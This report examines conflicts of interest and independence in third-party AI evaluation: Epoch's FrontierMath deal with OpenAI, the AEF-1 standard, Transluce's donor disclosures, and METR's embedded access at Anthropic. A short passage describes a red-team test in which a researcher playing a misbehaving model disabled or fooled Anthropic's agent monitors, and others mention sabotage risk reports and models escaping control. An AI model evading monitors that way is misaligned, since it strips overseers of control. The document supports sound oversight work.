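Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the model scored about 10 per cent, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. This doesn't mean that OpenAI lied. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a task. OpenAI might also have used an older set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290. The ARC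 Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, said that the public version was a different model and used less computing power, according to *Nobody's Perfect*.

The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, and if all 45 solved problems were among Epoch's 290, they alone would have produced a score of nearly 16 per cent. The different model and the extra computing power are more likely explanations. Memorised answers are less likely, because a model needs little computing power to repeat them, although the change of model weakens that inference.

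Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder, which is good evidence of its editorial freedom. The evidence would be stronger if the result had come before the scandal, which gave Epoch a strong reason to show that it was not protecting OpenAI. The test's questions were also less independent than the organization that ran it. Epoch called the 290 problems "private", but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that they were the original 300 minus ten that it had made public. OpenAI had the solutions to most of them.

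### The criticism and Epoch's later practice

Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Other critics had a narrower complaint. One LessWrong commenter objected to the concealment, but not to Epoch taking OpenAI's money or even giving it the solutions.

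Besiroglu largely accepted that complaint, writing that Epoch had made a mistake and should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition of the deal. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish that information.

Epoch AI seems to have kept that promise. On the web page for a 2025 symposium where mathematicians would finish the Tier 4 problems, it told prospective participants that OpenAI was paying and would have access to all but a held-out set. A March 2025 post reproduced by Lightnews, apparently Epoch's own, says the original held-out set had 53 questions and names the UK government's AI Security Institute as the funder of Epoch's evaluation work. Epoch's results pages now mention OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath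 problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the statement alongside its chart, so people who never visit Epoch's site can see it.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and commits Epoch to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It gives the amounts of most large donations, such as $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not of payments for its work with the companies, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on the companies whose models it tests. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, a financial interest that would raise questions if an auditor held it.

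Epoch has changed the terms of some projects as well as what it discloses. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch developed *Open Problems* independently and is its sole owner. Any company can buy the programs that check answers, although OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. Epoch also tested a Google DeepMind system on Tier 4 without letting its developers see the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the questions and collected the answers themselves, and that the system solved 23 of 48. Epoch lists this test among its company engagements, so withholding the problems did not remove the commercial tie.

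The benchmark also contained errors that better disclosure would not have revealed. Epoch found them in 42 per cent of the problems and released a second version in June 2026, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 work with OpenAI, so OpenAI seems to have had some part in repairing a test used to evaluate its own models. The results show no obvious favouritism. Model rankings stayed similar, and a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came first with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

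### What Epoch needed to declare

To judge the o3 score, readers needed to know that OpenAI paid for the test, owned the questions, could see nearly all the answers and could stop Epoch from discussing the arrangement. If Epoch had only thanked OpenAI for its support in the first version of the paper, readers would still have lacked most of this information. Access to the answers bears most directly on the score, because a funder that never sees the questions has much less opportunity to influence the result.

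Gag terms are the hardest to declare because they may forbid their own disclosure, so an evaluator has to refuse them before signing. One commenter on meemi's post suggested a partial remedy, in which outsiders ask evaluators whether they have an undisclosed funder and let them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply".

Mathematicians who contribute problems need the declaration before they start work, because they cannot take back a problem that OpenAI already owns. Readers who learn of a tie late can still revise their opinion of the score.

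FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, not safety, and OpenAI wanted a high score on it. In a test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon, the developer wants the model to refuse. A developer that saw the questions early could train the model to refuse those particular requests, and the model might then pass while still answering the same requests in different words. If the developer also owned the test, it could prevent a government institute from repeating the test.

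## The AEF-1 standard and a published declaration of ties

On 4 December 2025, a network of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum issued a standard for arrangements like the one between Epoch and OpenAI. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* requires evaluators, among other things, to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose the ties that bear on each evaluation. Transluce, the nonprofit that chairs the Forum, has published such a policy. It shows that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce 38 per cent of its revenue in 2025.

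### Who wrote the standard

Transluce, a research lab in San Francisco, also founded the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It adds that the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. By late November 2026 the Forum had twelve members, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026). One of them is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

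Staff of the member organisations wrote the rules. The lead authors cited by Kalkar and colleagues for AEF-1 include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. The invitation to the Forum's launch, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from those three organisations, RAND and AVERI, and announces the planned release of a new standard. Stosz was previously acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

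The members have a clear interest in what AEF-1 contains. It helps them stand apart from consultancies that do whatever a developer orders, and it supports their demands for more access and time. They also have a reason to write conflict rules that their own staff and donors can satisfy. But evaluators know better than most people how a developer can spoil an evaluation, for instance by allowing only a few days.

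### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and its conditions read like statements about finished work. For example, requirement 2.2 is that the "system provider" (the standard's term for the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

The conditions on access and resources depend mostly on the developer. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, meaning it can put its own questions to the model, and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has access, as Adan and colleagues point out, so it does not help a team that no developer will give access to.

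SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, describes how it applies these conditions. It tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, and requests versions without safety filters to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Its reports list the versions it received and state whether its access was insufficient, so readers can see what the developer withheld.

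Requirements 2.2 to 2.4 of AEF-1 cover ties. Requirement 2.2 prohibits developer control, and 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict of interest policy. Under 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes two of the items under 2.4, which are equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and staff who work on the evaluation while also working for the developer or a direct competitor. These rules mainly require disclosure, so an evaluation can satisfy AEF-1 and still involve substantial conflicts.

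The remaining conditions concern who controls the work and what readers learn about it. The evaluator must be free to decide the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio controls the analysis and writing, but shows the developer each report in advance so that the developer can identify confidential business information. It publishes the tests and settings it used, the results, and the dates on which it had access, but withholds material that could help someone make a weapon. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions.

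Compliance is voluntary, and evaluators claim it in different ways. SecureBio says it has adopted the standard. Transluce makes the narrower claim that its policy is consistent with requirement 2.3. METR published a completed AEF-1 checklist with its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. Neither Transluce's policy nor SecureBio's principles provide for outside checks on compliance. Accountants also write their own ethics codes, but a body such as ICAEW can discipline a member who breaks them.

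### Transluce's declaration

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, 32 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent came from OpenAI employees. The employees donated all of this money from their personal holdings without restricting it to particular projects, and the companies themselves gave nothing.

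Transluce could truthfully have declared only "no developer funding". Most readers would then have assumed that its income had nothing to do with the companies it evaluates.

The donations matter because employees of AI companies often own shares in them. A damaging report on Anthropic could make these donors poorer and less willing to give again, even if their donations are unrestricted. But some may give because they worry about AI, and a lenient report would disappoint them. Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's, so a suspicious reader has reason to look for harshness towards OpenAI as well as leniency towards Anthropic.

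Anthropic's employees supplied at least twice the share of revenue at which audit rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence. But the employees aren't a client, and Anthropic cannot cancel their donations as it could cancel a contract. This is less reassuring if there were only a few donors, and the policy does not state how many there were. Fifty engineers giving separately would have little influence over Transluce, but a single senior executive who gave the whole 32 per cent could threaten to withdraw nearly a third of its income, and might also influence its access to Anthropic's models.

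The policy also omits Transluce's total revenue and the donors' positions. The figures are for 2025, so they do not cover the period of Transluce's later work at OpenAI.

The other 62 per cent may also include money from people with ties to developers. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding and donated in April would not count, and neither would an outside investor. A foundation counts only if it is affiliated with a developer and run by substantially the same people, as the OpenAI Foundation is. Bak-Coleman similarly criticises AEF-1 for allowing an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

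Transluce may accept payment for evaluations, although it had not done any paid ones by November 2026. If it is paid, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator. The developer's disclosure is useful because many readers will see the results only in the developer's documents.

Transluce may also accept free resources such as compute credits, and promises to disclose them in any research that uses them. However, the policy defines funding as money, so a developer could give Transluce a great deal of free computing without any of it counting towards the revenue percentages. METR acknowledges similar help from developers, who have given it access and tokens (prepaid model use) for evaluations, research and engineering.

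Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers. Its staff, board members and contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. Transluce then takes steps such as recusing them or giving their work extra scrutiny. At a minimum, it bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant.

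This minimum has some gaps. The policy does not define "significant". It defines "direct equity" to exclude shares held through a diversified fund, but none of its rules use that term. Recusal is mandatory only for people who carry out an evaluation, not those who oversee it, and only when they have an interest in the developer being evaluated. An employee with Anthropic shares could therefore evaluate OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, unless Transluce decided otherwise. The policy also leaves former jobs and job offers to Transluce's judgement.

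Transluce promises to disclose relevant funding whenever it publishes findings about a particular system, which matters because few people will look up the policy itself. In August 2026 it published a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations about mental health. The study found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, although most would still help with requests such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) called it a "new independent evaluation". That description is defensible, but it omits the fact that employees of two major developers had supplied more than a third of Transluce's revenue the year before.

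### What a good declaration contains

Other bodies also want evaluators to declare conflicts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), includes "any potential conflicts of interest" in its minimum list, along with an evaluation's purpose, method, model settings and limitations. An evaluator could satisfy that general request with one vague sentence. Readers need more specific information, and neither Transluce's policy nor SecureBio's principles provide all of it.

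| Field | What to declare | Transluce | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Amount and share from each developer, its staff and its investors | Yearly shares from developers and current staff; no amounts | No organisation-wide figures |
| Payment for the evaluation | Who paid, and how much | Discloses whether it was paid | Discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report |
| Contingent payment | Whether any reward depends on the findings | No express ban | Banned |
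| Free resources | What the developer supplied, and its value | Disclosed where used; no promise to give a value | No specific rule |
| Staff ties | Shares, family ties, and past, present and prospective jobs | Reporting, with recusal for current jobs and significant financial interests | In a separate conflicts policy |
| Access | Versions, dates and anything withheld | No specific rule | Discloses versions and dates, and whether access was sufficient |
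| Test questions | Who owns them and who has seen the answers | No specific rule | Keeps some questions entirely private; discloses which tests it shares |
| Editorial control | Who had the final say | No funder may have it | SecureBio controls its own reports |
| Redaction | Who removed what kind of material, and whether it matters | No specific rule | Developers cannot remove unfavourable findings; states whether redactions affect conclusions |

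Readers can learn more about the organisation from Transluce's policy and more about each piece of work from SecureBio's principles. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no funding for others. Its reports disclose which arrangement applied, but not what share of SecureBio's budget such payments make up. Charging only for costs does not guarantee independence, since costs normally include the salaries of staff, who have an interest in keeping their jobs.

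SecureBio's rules on test questions address the problem at FrontierMath. It keeps one set of questions in-house and regularly compares models' results on it with their results on its other questions. For its other private tests, developers get overall scores but not the solutions, and may not train on any of the material. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer cannot present the findings out of context. It corrects its reports if it finds errors, and promises a dated log of changes to its principles. Transluce's policy has a date but no such log, so readers cannot tell from it which rules were in force during an earlier evaluation.

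### The letter of September 2026

In September 2026, after the heads of several frontier companies had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter setting terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, were among them. The letter sets five conditions:

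1. Embedded evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no reward depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and allows them to report where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. They allow publication after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
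4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and can be confident of continued funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter goes furthest beyond AEF-1 on access. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model may meet AEF-1's minimum. The letter would give evaluators access to the same systems, data and offices as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and would let them talk to employees one on one. It also calls for more than one evaluator, which AEF-1 is poorly suited to require because it is a standard for single evaluations. The experiments on disclosure suggest that having more than one evaluator would help readers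 discount a conflicted report.

The letter also comes closer to excluding control by a competitor. Requirement 2.2 of AEF-1 covers only the developer under evaluation, so Anthropic could control an organisation that evaluates OpenAI without breaching it. The letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, for example, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. It is unclear whether the letter would rule out the stake, because it doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership.

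Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. The letter's protections against retaliation partly address this, but the ones it spells out concern lawsuits and funding. A company can retaliate more quietly by not inviting an evaluator back, and the letter does not ask for guaranteed future access.

Gifts like those to Transluce would not breach the letter's financial limits, since they came from individuals and had no conditions attached. Evaluators would only have to disclose and mitigate any conflict the gifts created. Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did staff of METR, SecureBio, AVERI and other organisations that could gain work if companies accepted the letter's demands.

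### Does self-declaration work?

The obvious weakness of AEF-1 is that evaluators fill in their own checklists. Bak-Coleman looked for ties they had left out, and found the employment question especially narrow because it covers only jobs held at the same time. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits a former OpenAI employee with work on evaluations and infrastructure, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of that job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A co-author of Transluce's mental health study, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, had previously consulted for OpenAI.

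These examples show that an evaluator can answer every question on the checklist truthfully and still leave out ties that readers would want to know about. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, it correctly answered "No" to the employment question, although one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman learned of those talks from METR's own disclosures, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet about the conflict. None of these examples shows that anyone softened a finding.

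Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for running to about 19 pages, compared with about one for the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The comparison is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access and methods. A better criticism is that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, although medicine has dealt with the same problems for decades. For instance, the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology count ties to makers of competing products when they write guidelines. Panel members with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations they affect. The Forum could adopt such rules without much difficulty, starting by asking about jobs in the past four years and any job under discussion.

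The field's small size is harder to fix. Bak-Coleman's map of the Forum's connections shows investors in AI companies funding charities that in turn fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded an AI insurance company and signed the Forum's letter. Researchers who write about evaluator independence belong to the same group. Brundage signed the letter, as did Robert Trager, a co-author of Adan and colleagues, and Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, co-authors of Charnock and colleagues. Outsiders may reasonably wonder whether members of this group would judge one another's declarations strictly.

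Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators relied on charities funded by oil money. The comparison is effective in showing why evaluators may not appear independent, but it is weaker evidence that their findings are biased, partly because their ties could bias them in different directions. Money from people with AI shares gives evaluators a reason to reassure the public. But many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common, and their money gives evaluators a reason to alarm the public. Bak-Coleman also has a view on the risk of catastrophe, and describes claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank claims". Excluding everyone with such ties would also remove many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

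Defenders of a common minimum can reply that it makes omissions visible, and Bak-Coleman's own work supports them. Readers can notice a missing former job much more easily when a checklist asks for it. A direct question also makes concealment riskier, because an evaluator that answers falsely has lied and can no longer call the omission an oversight. This is a good reason to lengthen the list of questions. But readers may take a completed checklist as proof of independence, just as some people in the disclosure experiments trusted an adviser more for admitting a conflict.

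Readers can check a published declaration only for ties that leave a public trace, such as a former job, a company investment or a credit in a system card. Donations, private shareholdings and conversations about jobs usually leave none. Readers have to take Transluce's figure of 32 per cent for Anthropic employees on trust. An outside accountant could check such figures against the donation records without revealing donors' names, much like the backchecks in Gujarat.

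The Forum accepts that conditions like these need enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, a body that would accredit evaluators and provide independent funding. If this worked, evaluators would depend less on gifts from developers' staff and would no longer decide for themselves whether they qualified. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly constructed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That objection could apply to an accreditor run by the same small circle.

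## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, much the same access to its systems as its own employees have. Three weeks later, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so the argument about its independence concerns editorial control, personal ties, the source of its donations and Anthropic's power to end METR's access.

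METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

### Reviews from outside

By October 2026, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR judges whether the argument is sound. The first covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus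 4.6, again with an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). A reviewer who has both versions can tell whether the public one leaves out anything that weakens the argument.

METR's May 2026 review was less favorable to Anthropic. The company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though the risk could still have been low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists nonpublic material that METR still had from the March review, including five passages missing from the public sabotage report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

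METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. METR chose its own questions, whereas someone reviewing a company's risk report mostly has to work with the questions the company chose to answer. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no other editorial control. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it noted this in the report.

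A METR researcher had also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks early in 2026, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An evaluator who could only send questions to a public model could not have run this test.

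### Amodei's pledge and the October arrangement

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed extending this kind of visit to every frontier company. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), called for each company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to providing it whether or not other companies followed.

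The evaluators would need to be inside the company for the last part of their task, because a finished model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it or what the developer noticed and ignored along the way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledge and similar ones from other companies, but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo could expect to be hired for such work, so it has an interest in companies taking the idea seriously.

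Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and a place to work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team can, according to Akinai's (春夏冬, 2026) Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public, but that some of the information that bears on safety would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. This makes the evaluator's independence more important than in an ordinary test, because readers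 cannot see everything METR saw and sometimes have only its judgement to go on. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio and pays Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

### Who controls the text

METR writes up its own findings, and Anthropic reviews them before publication. Akinai reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analyses under the October arrangement, but EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may tell readers whether Anthropic required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

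METR's earlier and later work shows how much these terms vary, even between two publications a few weeks apart.

| Work | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Approve which of its non-public evidence appeared | No other important redactions, except where noted |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
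| Review of a report on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Veto publication and redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most direct role in wording the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) did the work under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and the agreed text went into Anthropic's system card. Readers of the system card would not know who had written which sentence, but a note on METR's website explains the process.

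Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether. This was the strongest power on the list, and Anthropic did not use it. The reviewers made minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the writers know about it from the start, but readers at least learned that it existed.

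### What METR found in November

The assessment of 5 November tested the new openness on a subject that Anthropic had strong reasons to keep secret. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's use of AI in research was speeding up improvements to its models. If the speedup is large, each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, and companies and governments have less time to deal with any problem they discover.

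Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Some of this data, such as forecasts for a future model, had never been available to outsiders. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

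Anthropic announced employee-like access only after about nine of the eleven weeks had passed. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The assessment therefore shows more about how Anthropic handles redactions than about what six people with desks and company laptops can find out.

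METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement, so some apparently did not.

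The main public evidence is a measure called AECI, Anthropic's own version of an index by which Epoch AI compares the general ability of models. METR's results depended on the choice of data and method:

| Calculation | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
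| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would mean that the main estimate is too high.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that the whole exercise is limited because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while real research often has no clear answer.

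The evaluators' access visibly affected the results. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Including the latest of these raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published in an earlier system card.

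METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how much uncertainty it left out. This is the best example so far of what embedded or nearly embedded evaluators can add.

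In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who wrote separately about the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had passed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

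### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to conceal.

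This right is far wider than the one Charnock and colleagues proposed for embedded assessments, which would let a developer redact only narrowly defined material and give the evaluator the final say. Almost everything METR learned inside Anthropic was non-public, so the wording would have let Anthropic remove evidence merely because it was embarrassing. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it let METR publish a conclusion that many readers found alarming.

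A narrower rule might have made little difference here. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter allows companies to protect intellectual property, and competitors could use a description of what makes Anthropic's research faster to speed up their own. Publishing it could also worsen the danger that METR was trying to measure. Anthropic also has some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

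The missing evidence still weakens the report for outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important claim about the future, but readers can't examine the reasoning. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so a competent second team might have reached a different view from the same documents.

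Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity some weeks before the assessment appeared, takes a stricter view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. On this view, the evidence has to be public so that researchers can argue about it and eventually agree on standards. Financial auditors can ask for trust on the basis of confidential documents partly because other accountants know what the auditors should have done with them, but METR cannot yet rely on that kind of shared knowledge.

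The May review is stronger evidence of METR's independence than the November finding, since Anthropic gained nothing from hearing that its argument was inadequate. The November finding went beyond Anthropic's public statement, but a high estimate also suited Anthropic. It supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, in which he named AI's acceleration of AI research as a chief concern, and it made Anthropic's models look good at research. Some evidence also suggests that METR did not simply find what it already believed. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

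### Money, tokens and donors

METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so it is stricter than Transluce, which received 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue from such people. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it does not need Anthropic's business.

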